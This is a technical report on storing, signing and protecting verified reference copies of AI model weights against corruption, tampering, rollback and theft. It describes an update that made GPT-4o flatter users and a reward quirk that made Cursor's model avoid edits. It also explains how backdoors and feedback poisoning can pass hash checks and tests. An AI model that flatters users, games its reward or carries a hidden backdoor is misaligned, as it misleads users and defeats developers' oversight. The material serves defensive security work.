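# Keeping Verified Reference Model Weights Separate from a Frequently Updated Deployed Model

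## What a reference copy is and what it is for

A reference copy of an AI model is a fixed set of the model's weights that a developer verifies by a stated method and stores separately from the deployed model, which answers users and may change several times a day. Because the reference copy does not change, the developer can restore the service from it, compare later versions with it, and show an auditor exactly which model an evaluation covered. An ordinary backup mainly serves the first purpose.

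### Weights, training and updates

A large language model consists of files of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller amount of code that runs calculations on them. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in the network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Training starts with weights that encode nothing useful and adjusts them over many examples so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Because nobody writes the weights by hand and researchers still poorly understand how models work internally, a developer has to run and test the model to find out how a set of weights behaves.

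A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment. Developers routinely save checkpoints during training and record the model's error at each one, as Banerjee and Aarne note in *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy study of tampering with AI systems.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as radiological images, answers that people have rated, or mathematics problems with checkable solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their number, so a fine-tuned checkpoint is as large as its base model.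 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason developers keep fine-tuning a model after release instead of pre-training a new one.

Developers change a deployed model for several reasons. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists shifting data, changing user behaviour, new regulation and demand for new capabilities. Some developers retrain on a schedule, while others wait until performance falls or the systems that supply the data change.

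The survey uses "drift" to mean that the world changes while the model stays the same. "Drift" can also mean that the model's own behaviour changes, as small changes from each update accumulate. This second sense matters more for reference copies, because a fixed reference helps a developer see how the model has changed. It doesn't address changes in the world, and it becomes more out of date the longer the developer keeps it.

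Developers update deployed models at very different rates. OpenAI made five major updates to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT between its launch and May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). Cursor, which makes programming tools, releases a new checkpoint of its Composer model as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

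### A running example: two terabytes every five hours

Take a model with one trillion weights, each of which occupies two bytes. The whole model then fills

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB).

The model's developer releases a new version every five hours, or 4.8 versions a day, 144 in thirty days and about 1,750 in a year. The model's size is realistic because Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The example also assumes that an update may alter any of the weights, so every version is a complete new file of 2 TB.

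Keeping every version for a year would take about 3,500 TB of storage, but a single version takes 2 TB, which is trivial for a company that can run such a model. The hard parts are deciding which version to keep and being able to say later what the company knew about it.

### Three checkpoints that people call the reference

An engineer, an auditor and a researcher may all speak of "the reference" and mean different files.

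The researcher may mean the pretrained base model, from which all later versions descend. It can stay fixed for months while the products built on it are replaced. Cursor, for instance, built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A base model is useful for starting new training, but it would be a poor replacement for a failed service because it lacks the fine-tuning that taught the deployed model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

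An auditor will usually use "reference copy" to mean the release that went through formal evaluation. The developer or outside testers ran the full set of capability and safety tests on this checkpoint, and their written results describe it. When updates are frequent, the deployed model soon differs from the evaluated checkpoint. If a full evaluation takes two weeks, the developer in the running example will have replaced the deployed model 67 times before the results arrive.

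For an on-call engineer, the reference is the last version known to work. It may be only five hours old, so restoring it loses almost none of the recent improvements. But the evidence that it works may be only a short automatic test and a few hours of use, and the version includes any gradual changes from earlier updates.

Suppose the developer formally evaluated version 0 and thirty days have passed. Version 144 now answers users, and version 143 is the last one known to work. If the developer has kept only version 143, it no longer has the version it evaluated. If it has kept only version 0, it can recover from a failure but would lose a month of improvements. Storing both checkpoints and the base model takes 6 TB, so there is little reason to keep only one of the checkpoints.

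### What "verified" can mean

The word "verified" covers three separate claims about a checkpoint.

- **The file is the expected one.** Every bit matches the file that the developer meant to keep. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, can settle this with a yes or a no.
- **Its history is documented.** Records show which earlier checkpoint it came from, what data and training produced it, and who approved it. This is the checkpoint's provenance, and it is only as good as the people and systems that kept the records.
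- **Its behaviour passed stated tests.** Someone ran the model on a known set of tests and the results met a known standard. Tests sample behaviour, so they leave open what the model does on inputs that nobody tried.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that a model can behave badly even when its weights are intact and their history is known. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI traced the problem to its own training. It had changed the reward signals used in fine-tuning, and it believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably added to the problem, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone damaged or swapped a file. A hash check would have passed, since the servers were running the weights that OpenAI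 had meant to release, and OpenAI knew enough about how those weights were made to name a likely cause. Willison records that the behaviour was bad enough for the company to change the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night and begin a full return to the previous version the next day.

The episode also shows a weakness in the claim about behaviour. OpenAI's evaluations before release had "generally looked good", and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead with the release. The update had passed the tests OpenAI relied on, but the same file would presumably have failed a test for flattery. The word "verified" therefore tells readers little about how a checkpoint behaves unless they also know which tests it passed and when.

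Conversely, if a storage fault flips one of the 16 trillion bits in a 2 TB file, the hash no longer matches, though every test score may stay the same.

Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. To stop an attacker from replacing a model's weights with a poisoned set, they recommend checksums (hashes used for checking files), signed checkpoints and a check of provenance at each stage of development. These measures check the file and its history, but they do not detect a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions) that entered through the training data. A checkpoint with such a backdoor can have the correct hash and orderly records. It can also pass its tests, because the backdoor may stay dormant until something triggers it.

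### The failures a reference answers

The simplest case is accidental corruption, where a disk fails, a copy stops halfway, or a software fault writes the wrong bytes. The developer needs to notice the damage and fetch an intact file.

Deliberate tampering calls for the same remedy, but an adversary tries to avoid notice. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the possible results of stolen or altered weights. Crude alterations are fairly easy to catch. Banerjee and Aarne argue that adding random noise to the weights, for example, raises the model's error noticeably above the figures recorded with earlier checkpoints. They worry more about an attacker replacing the whole model with one trained to perform normally. To detect that, the developer needs an independent record of what the file should be.

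In a bad update, the developer trains, approves and correctly installs a new version that is worse than the old one, with no damage or intruder involved. Jackson and colleagues test every candidate before release because it may have become worse in unexpected ways. When tests miss a problem, as OpenAI's did, the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint, which is possible only if it kept one.

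Slow drift is harder to see because each update looks acceptable. Suppose that each update in the running example lowers the share of requests the model handles correctly by 0.1 percentage points, and that the release test rejects a version only if it scores more than 0.5 points below its predecessor. Every version passes, yet after thirty days the model has lost 14.4 points. Real updates do not all lower the score, so the example exaggerates the loss, but it shows why comparing each version only with the previous one is not enough. The same test run against version 0 would have rejected the sixth update.

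A quirk in the reward for Cursor's Composer model made asking a clarifying question safer than attempting a risky edit, and the model began to edit code less often. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Drift and tampering can also overlap. Banerjee and Aarne describe how attackers could coax a model into giving undesirable answers and then give those answers a "thumbs up". A company that trains on user feedback would then gradually teach its model the attackers' preferences, even though no one had broken into its systems. Comparing the model with a fixed reference could reveal the shift, but not who caused it.

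### Restoring, comparing, proving and anchoring

Restoring deals with corruption, tampering and bad updates, provided the failure happened after the reference copy was made. For most bad updates, the last version known to work is the natural choice. After tampering, restoring that version may be dangerous. If nobody can date the intrusion, the developer may have to go back much further, to a checkpoint from before the attacker could have had access.

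The developer can compare two models' files to check whether anything has changed, which is useful when nothing should have. The files of version 0 and version 144 are supposed to differ, so comparing them doesn't help. The developer has to give both models the same inputs and compare what they do.

A reference copy also lets the developer prove which weights the evaluators tested. If the evaluation report includes the hash of version 0, the developer can later produce the file, and anyone with access to it can confirm that its hash matches. An outside expert could then repeat a disputed test on the same weights. This evidence does not show how version 144 behaves, because it concerns only version 0.

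Anchoring means using the reference to limit how much the model can change in further training. The developer can start the next round of training from the reference instead of the latest version, which discards the accumulated side effects along with the improvements. It can also keep training the latest version but reduce its reward whenever its answers move away from those of the reference. Either way, any flaw in the reference passes into the resulting model.

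### Known-good images in older computing

Computer engineers faced most of these problems earlier with firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine and controls its hardware. Corrupted firmware can be worse than a corrupted operating system because it can leave a computer unable to start at all. In May 2018, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published firmware guidelines as Special Publication 800-193, which it announced in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018). The guidelines cover protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any changes that happen anyway, and recovering from them.

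*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017, draft) describes two ways to recover corrupt firmware. Some computers detect the corruption and reload the firmware from a backup image stored separately, such as on a second memory chip or a hidden part of the hard drive. On others, a person at the machine replaces the firmware with a "known good version". The chip maker Microchip lists tampering, memory corruption and failed updates as the possible causes of a corrupted image. The list for AI models is similar but also includes slow drift. A firmware developer can read the code that differs between two versions, but an update to the model in the running example may change a trillion numbers, and no one can tell from reading them how the model's behaviour has changed.

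Regenscheid also warns that the version a recovery policy selects may be the one the attackers exploited, and that reinstalling it can start a cycle of attack and recovery. This risk applies directly to weights. It is also why some devices block old firmware, which protects them against rollback attacks, where an intruder installs an outdated version to bring back its known faults. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, explains the drawback that a device that revokes the old version at once leaves its owner unable to return to the last-known-good copy if the new one has errors. The alternative is to revoke the old version only after a management service signals that the new one shows no faults. A developer on a five-hour schedule has very little time to judge this before the next version arrives.

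## Proving that a copy is the reference

Before a developer restores version 0 or shows it to an auditor, someone must confirm that the stored file is the one the evaluators tested. Comparing it with another 2 TB copy only helps if that copy is trustworthy. Developers therefore compute a hash when they verify a model, sign the hash, and recompute it whenever they use the file.

### From a directory of files to one hash

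SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so the hash can identify 2 TB of weights.

A large model is usually stored as many files. Suppose the developer in the running example splits the weights into 400 files of 5 GB each. The same directory holds a configuration file, which describes the shape of the network, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. Two computers may list these files in different orders, and hashing them in a different order gives a different result. The developer therefore has to use the same order every time, such as alphabetical order by file path.

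Joining all the files into one stream before hashing would also lose the boundaries between them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a study of how model files reach the servers that run them, rejects this method as ill-defined and hashes each file separately. This produces a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list pairing each file's path with its hash. If anyone alters, renames or removes a file, the files no longer match the manifest.

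### How long hashing takes

SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, because each step needs the result of the one before. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, measured this for a small Python library that checks saved models before loading them. It processed 307 to 312 MiB per second (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). At 310 MiB/s, one stream would hash the example model in

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ (310 × 1,048,576) ≈ 6,150 seconds, or about 1.7 hours.

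That is a third of the time between releases. The estimate is rough because Dhekne tested files of at most 1 GiB and read each one into memory beforehand. The job would take longer with a slow disk and less time with a faster processor.

The developer can save most of this time by splitting the weights into 2,000 chunks of 1 GB and hashing several at once. Hashing 16 chunks at a time would take about 6.4 minutes in total, if the storage can deliver 5.2 GB per second.

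GPUs, the chips that run most large models, can hash many more chunks in parallel. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose running the check on the GPU and claim that this cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They put the memory bandwidth of the fastest GPUs at up to 3 TB/s, but the bandwidth of the link that carries data into a GPU at only 32 GB/s.

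| Where the limit lies | Data rate | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One stream at Modelstamp's speed | 0.325 GB/s | 1.7 hours |
| Sixteen such streams | 5.2 GB/s | 6.4 minutes |
| One link into a GPU | 32 GB/s | 63 seconds |
| GPU memory, theoretical limit | 3,000 GB/s | under 1 second |

Gan and Ghodsi's *Sentry* (2025), another GPU system, sped up what it calls the time-critical phases of checking a model by up to 269 times. If the whole 1.7-hour job sped up that much, it would take 23 seconds, but the GPUs would have to receive 87 GB per second, nearly three times what one such link carries. Beyond a certain point, faster hashing doesn't shorten the job because data can't reach the GPU quickly enough.

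The timing of the hashing matters more. Kliukovkin downloaded a 140 GB file in about 2,220 seconds. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while reading the file again afterwards to hash it added 53.4%. At the same rate, a second pass over 2 TB would take 4.7 hours, almost the whole interval between releases. The test machine had a slow disk, and downloading 2 TB to it would take nearly nine hours, so the developer in the example would need faster storage anyway. Hashing during the download would still add almost no time as long as the disk or network was slower than the processor.

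### Checking one chunk with a Merkle tree

The 2,000 chunk hashes still have to become one. A Merkle tree does this by joining neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashing each pair:

parent = H(left hash followed by right hash)

Repeating this takes the number of hashes from 2,000 to 1,000, then 500, and so on down to 1. The last hash is the root, which depends on every bit of the model.

To check only chunk 700, an auditor hashes it, joins the result to the stored hash of its neighbour, and hashes the pair. The auditor repeats the joining and hashing at each higher level until only one hash remains. If that hash equals the published root, the chunk is intact. There are 11 levels, because 2,000 chunks is just below 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the auditor needs 11 stored hashes (352 bytes in all) and 11 hash calculations after the first. At Modelstamp's speed the check takes about three seconds, nearly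 all of it spent hashing the chunk.

With chunks this large, a plain list of all 2,000 hashes would work almost as well, since it takes up only 64 kilobytes. The tree is more useful when the chunks are small. With 1 MB chunks, the list grows to 64 MB, but checking one chunk with the tree requires only 21 other hashes. Either method also shows which chunk failed, so the developer can replace it without fetching the whole model again.

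Spoczynski and Melara also use the tree to save work after an update by keeping the hashes of unchanged parts and recomputing only the branches above the changed ones. This helps when an update changes only a few files, but it saves nothing in the running example, where an update may alter any weight and therefore every chunk.

### Signing the manifest

A hash is useful only if the person checking it knows the right value. An attacker who can replace the weights may also be able to replace a manifest stored beside them. Dhekne tried this with an unsigned manifest, and Modelstamp accepted the replacements because the new manifest matched the new weights.

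To prevent this, the developer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Modelstamp optionally uses one shared secret for both signing and checking, so anyone who can check a model this way can also forge one. That may be acceptable inside a single team, but an auditor needs a public-key signature, which they can check but cannot produce.

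The main shared format for such signatures is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that is separate from the model's files and doesn't change them. It contains the hash of every file in the bundle, optional notes, and one signature over the whole manifest. The bundle can include the configuration, tokenizer and datasets as well as the weights. In the running example, the manifest would have 402 entries, and signing it would take almost no time once the hashes were computed.

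Developers can sign models with ordinary keys, company certificates or Sigstore, a set of free signing services. With Sigstore, the training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a log then records the signature and certificate, so that a rogue insider cannot secretly release a model in the company's name. Google, which helped develop the signing software, says that anyone can audit the public log. However, the log exposes a false release only if someone is monitoring it.

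A public log would also show competitors how often the developer signs a new version. OMS allows a private Sigstore log, which hides this, but outsiders then have to trust the developer's own record.

### Who signs models today

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes itself in its NGC Catalog. A user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then checks them with an open-source program. NVIDIA recommends checking the program's hash too, since a fake verifier could approve anything. The certificate comes from the catalog's own server, so a user who saved it before a break-in there is better protected than one who downloads it again with each model.

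Google released the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025 with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, a security company. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has been adding signatures since. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF group behind OMS, described the work in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (July 2026). Kaggle's upload software creates the signature, and its servers verify it.

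Version 1.1 of the software, released around October 2025, added support for hardware security keys. In July 2026, Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon and was still working towards version 2. The current format holds one signed claim per file, so a model that has passed through many stages could have dozens of signature files. Version 2 should combine them. Maruseac's group first proposed a document with one claim per line, but an attacker could then delete a line, and the group had not yet settled on a format.

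### Checking before loading

A signature protects a service only if the service checks it. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch, which load and run models, will eventually refuse a model whose signature fails the check. For now, developers have to add the check themselves.

Model weights need a signature during training as well as at release. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a checkpoint from which the training job then restarted. Google recommends checking the signature when a model is uploaded to a hub, when a company deploys it, and when another training run starts from it.

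Kliukovkin designed such a check for KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models. When a KServe server starts, a small program downloads the weights from storage. Kliukovkin puts the check in this program because it is the only part of the platform that handles every downloaded byte. In strict mode, the server does not start if a hash differs, the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. A missing signature has to count as a failure because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. The same attacker could also stop new servers from starting this way, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposed design when the study appeared.

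Red Hat's *Release Notes* for its signing product introduce another tool, the Model Validation Operator. Kliukovkin points out that it checks files only after they arrive, and only for services an administrator has marked. Neither check covers weights already in memory, which need other methods.

### A valid signature can be old

Every signature the developer in the running example has made remains valid. Suppose version 60 gave dangerous answers to a certain kind of request, and version 61 fixed the fault. An attacker who controls the storage replaces version 144 with version 60 and its original signature. The hashes match, and the signature is genuine because the developer did sign version 60. Nothing in those files shows that 84 newer versions exist.

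Dhekne tried a rollback attack on Modelstamp by giving it an older signed model with its manifest. The library accepted them, as expected from its design. Kliukovkin warns that an attacker could also substitute a different model from the same signer, such as a small experimental one.

In one of the KServe proposal's two partial defences, an operator writes the expected hash into the service's settings, so that a server configured for version 144 rejects version 60. This works as long as the attacker cannot edit the settings, which Kliukovkin assumes. But the developer has to change the expected hash 4.8 times a day, and whoever controls that process can set it to an old version's hash.

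The operator can also require a particular model name and, where the signature includes one, a version number. This is called version binding, and it stops the attacker from passing off version 60 as version 144. However, a server that still expects version 144 cannot detect that version 145 is out. Kliukovkin leaves the question of freshness open.

Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can keep a server on an old version. With each release, the developer can sign a short statement that this version is current for the next ten hours, and the attack works only until that statement expires. The server needs a reliable clock, and if the signing system fails for more than ten hours, no new server can start. The signature on the weights themselves should not expire, because years later an auditor may still need to check version 0.

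Another remedy is for each server to keep a counter of the highest version number it has accepted and refuse anything lower. As with firmware, this also blocks the developer's own rollbacks, so the developer has to sign the old weights again as version 145 to go back from version 144 to version 143.

A hash chain records the order of events as well as their number. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a system that trains decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, on private data. The program runs in trusted hardware, which protects it from the machine's operator, but it saves its progress in an encrypted file on the operator's disk. To protect privacy, it limits how much it computes from the data. If a dishonest operator restored an older file, the program would lose its record of how much of that limit it had used.

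To prevent this, the program extends a chain with every new input:

new value = H(previous value followed by new input)

The system writes the new counter value to a separate protected module before it starts the calculation. Afterwards it saves its progress to a file with the same value, and next time it accepts the file only if that value matches the one in the module. After a crash it may repeat only the latest input. An earlier system, ElephantDP, updated its counter only after the calculation, so an operator could stop the program just before the update, learn something from how long it had run, and repeat the process without limit.

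The chain, which Kirschte and colleagues adapted from an older system called Memoir, needs only a module that can store and return a value. A developer could apply it to weights by using the root hash of each release as the input. A server holding the value for version 144 would reject version 60 and detect any change to the recorded sequence of releases. This would be a new use of the method, and like counters, it would fail if the attacker could overwrite the stored value.

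### When the right model fails to match

A mismatch does not always mean that someone has tampered with the model. Developers often quantize weights, storing each number with less precision to save memory. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would shrink the example model from 2 TB to 0.5 TB and change the hash of every weight file. Re-sharding, which divides the same weights into a different number of files, also breaks the match. So does converting them to another file format, even if every weight keeps its exact value. Encryption raises a similar problem, because a signature on the encrypted file does not match the decrypted one. Kliukovkin lists the choice of which version to sign as unresolved.

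If a copy has been re-sharded or converted to another format, the developer can hash the weight values instead of the files. The developer first puts each named block of weights into a fixed order and number format, so the hash doesn't depend on how the weights are split across files. Quantization changes the values, so an auditor can instead repeat the quantization on the reference copy and compare the result with the quantized copy. This works only if the software produces exactly the same output every time.

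Otherwise the developer can sign the quantized model separately, with a statement that it came from the reference. Maruseac wants version 2 of OMS to include such statements. The auditor then has to trust whoever did the conversion.

### What a match leaves out

If the manifest covers only the weights, someone could replace the tokenizer without causing a mismatch. The model would then receive the wrong units of text, and its answers could change completely. OMS avoids this when the developer includes the tokenizer and configuration in the bundle.

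A service usually stores its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model before each conversation, separately from the weights. When OpenAI changed these instructions during the GPT-4o episode, the model's behaviour changed while its weights stayed the same. The OMS software treats a model as a collection of files, so it could sign a file of instructions with little change. Maruseac plans to extend it to the instruction files that AI agents use.

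The software that runs the model can change too. Modelstamp records the versions of Python and certain packages when it saves a model, then compares them before loading. In the 14 situations Dhekne tested, Modelstamp reported every relevant change, such as an update to scikit-learn from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and ignored changes to unrelated packages. But its list covers tools for smaller, traditional models and leaves out PyTorch, and it does not record GPU drivers. For a large language model, the developer would need a much fuller record of the software and hardware. By default, Modelstamp also loads the model after a mismatch, giving only a warning.

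### Testing whether two different files are related

A hash cannot show that two models are similar, because changing one weight out of a trillion alters the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole model. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit instead tests whether two different files are related. The question arises when a supplier says that a quantized or fine-tuned model came from a known reference, or when someone uploads a model under a famous name. Maruseac says that security researchers have posted malicious models labelled Llama, the name of Meta's model family, to show that a model's name doesn't prove where it came from.

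Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so two models that share a base tend to have similar weights at the same positions, while models trained separately from random starting points do not. Quantization preserves most of this similarity because it rounds each weight to a nearby value. An auditor who has both files can therefore look for signs that the models are related by measuring how closely their weights agree.

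Comparing a quantized copy with version 0 gives a degree of similarity, and someone has to decide how much is enough. A high score would support the claim that the copy descends from version 0. It would not rule out tampering, because an attacker who fine-tuned a backdoor into version 0 would also produce a closely similar model.

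## Storing the reference apart and limiting who can reach it

The developer can use a hash to detect that someone has replaced or damaged version 0, but not to restore it. If one password opens both the training system and the reference storage, an intruder or a faulty clean-up script can erase everything at once. The developer therefore needs to store the reference where the systems that change every five hours cannot alter it.

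### A layout with three stores

Suppose the developer in the running example uses three stores. The training system writes each new version to a working store. A release store holds approved versions, and the servers that answer users can read from it but not write to it. A third store, the vault, holds the reference copies.

Neither the training system nor the servers have an account on the vault. When the developer approves a new reference, a small program inside the vault fetches the file from the working store, checks its hash and signature, and saves it. When a server or a training run needs the reference, the same program puts a copy in the release store. An intruder who takes over the training system can submit a bad file to the vault but cannot change the files already there. But if the intruder alters a candidate before the developer signs it, the vault will store the altered version.

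Much of this follows standard advice. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) lists controls for model weights, including role-based access, separate systems for processing weights, and regular checks with hashes and signatures. The list does not include write-once or offline copies, which come from ordinary backup practice.

### What each part stops, and how it fails

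Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. This protects the file from mistakes, ransomware, and intruders who have a valid password. It fails if the date passes without anyone extending it, or if an administrator has the power to move the date earlier. It doesn't prevent theft, because a thief only has to read the file.

If the vault has separate accounts and keys, an intruder who steals a training engineer's password can't use it to get in. The usual weakness is something the vault and the training systems still share, such as a login service or the email account that receives password resets. Encryption keys need the same care as the files, because if someone destroys the vault's only key, nobody can read the files, even if write-once storage has kept them intact.

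An offline copy sits on a drive that is disconnected from every network, preferably in another building. Remote attackers cannot reach it, nor can software faults that spread through the connected stores. But drives can fail without warning, so someone has to connect the drive occasionally to check the copy's hash, and malware could reach it while it is connected. The drive is also small enough for a thief to carry in a pocket.

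Two-person authorization, which NIST calls dual authorization, requires two authorized people to approve certain actions. It prevents one dishonest or deceived employee from taking those actions alone, and it limits what an intruder can do with one stolen password. Two people can still collude, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make this harder. A more common problem is probably that approval becomes routine. If all 1,750 releases a year needed two approvals, the approvers would soon stop looking closely. They would have only 12 approvals a year to consider if the rule covered only new references and the developer made one each month.

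NIST also warns about the delay in emergencies that need an immediate response. The developer could let one on-call engineer restore an approved reference, but require two people to replace, delete or export it. However, one person could then restore an old version with known faults.

Logs kept on another system record who read, copied or approved what, and the vault's administrators cannot edit them. They help the developer work out when an intrusion happened. An intruder may stop the vault from sending records, so an interruption in the records has to trigger an alarm. Developers have little official guidance on what to record about models. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents, including records of a model's life cycle and provenance.

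### One administrator on both sides

All of these parts can fail together if one person administers both the training system and the vault. That person can shorten the write-once period, delete the key, create a second account to approve their own request, and switch off the logs. An intruder who takes over that person's laptop can do the same.

According to ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), a 2014 White House memorandum required measures on classified networks to reduce the particular risks posed by privileged users. ODNI, which oversees US intelligence agencies, then matched such requirements to controls in NIST's security catalogue.

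The remedy is to give the vault its own administrators and login service, and to prevent its administrators and those of the deployed model from granting themselves each other's rights. A small company without enough staff for this could give the offline copy, or part of the key, to an outside custodian.

The approval rule also has to be enforced technically, because a written rule that an administrator can skip would leave the original problem in place. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) suggest splitting a cryptographic secret between people so that no one can act alone.

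### RAND's five security levels

How much protection the stored reference weights need depends on who might attack them. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organized crime groups and insiders |
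| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies and similar institutions |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those institutions |

The report identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated how feasible each was for each kind of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

A developer worried about its own administrators should look first at SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, gives a detailed proposal for that level. It consists of 262 controls adapted from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and addresses 31 attack methods that the researchers consider highly feasible. They designed the controls so that a company could add them step by step within six to 12 months, though a real company might take longer. Even if the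 developer in the running example finished in six months, it would release about 880 versions in that time.

### The SL5 draft

The document by Thiergart and colleagues is version 0.1 of a standard for the highest level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, published it in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They call the document a preliminary draft and expect significant changes, so anyone planning to build to it should look for a later version first. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips.

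The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and every system that works directly on their weights to train, run or study them. Only approved, signed code can run in an enclave, and engineers may not use interactive coding tools there. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Transfers that exceed an enclave's outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

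Two authorized people must be in the secure zones at all times, and at least one person with the highest clearance must help approve any operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorization especially important because a private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can.

Two families of NIST controls set most of the technical rules. The first, system and communications protection (SC), mainly covers isolation and secrecy. Chips must encrypt the data they exchange, and each chip must be able to block its host computer's access to its memory and stored keys. Traffic between facilities passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose it. Any cable carrying enclave traffic out of the secure zone needs a hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. The rules also ban wireless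 devices, cameras and microphones from the zone.

The second family, system and information integrity (SI), covers what enters the system and what runs on it. Developers must treat poisoned training data and malicious prompts as malicious code, and keep samples for study. Chips must check their own start-up, accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and run only signed programs. An attacker could still smuggle data out by chaining approved operations, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, or that developers could merge operations into larger units and check those for leaks. They also require continuous attestation, which is signed hardware evidence of what a chip has loaded.

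None of these SC and SI controls covers backups, write-once storage or hashes of stored weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave many other measures to existing high-security standards, so the omission does not mean they think backups are unnecessary. But a developer who built only what the draft describes could lose version 0 if a disk failed, even if the weights were protected from spies.

The SL5 network also has no public-facing systems, so the deployed model in the running example could not answer its users from there. The reference copy could stay inside, but if version 144 runs on ordinary servers, a thief has an easier target that is probably worth as much as version 0. The enclave then mainly protects the integrity of the reference and does little to keep the company's models secret.

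RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running models, using data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Its researchers believe developers can build these facilities today with proven technology, but acknowledge that they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. They recommend the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facilities would be a poor fit for a service that changes every five hours.

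Thiergart and colleagues are more cautious about current chips. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for some protections, and that commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. The Institute for Security and Technology, the group's parent organisation, acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach SL5.

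### How quickly a full copy could leave

The most unusual part of the draft is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave, which prevents a thief inside from sending the weights out quickly even if nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the rate because it depends on the size of the model and on the attacker.

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than anything that has to leave. In the running example, they are the thing that has to leave. If the developer trains inside an enclave and sends each full version to servers outside it, the link must carry

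2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 18,000 seconds ≈ 0.89 billion bits per second (0.89 Gbit/s).

A thief who gained control of that link could take a complete copy in five hours. In general,

time to steal a full copy = time between releases × size of a full copy ÷ size of one update.

Smaller updates therefore allow a much lower cap. The developer might send only the weights that changed, or train an adapter and send that.

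| Sent every five hours | Rate needed | Time to steal 2 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| The full 2 TB | 0.89 Gbit/s | 5 hours |
| 20 GB (1%) | 8.9 Mbit/s | 21 days |
| 2 GB (0.1%) | 0.89 Mbit/s | 208 days |

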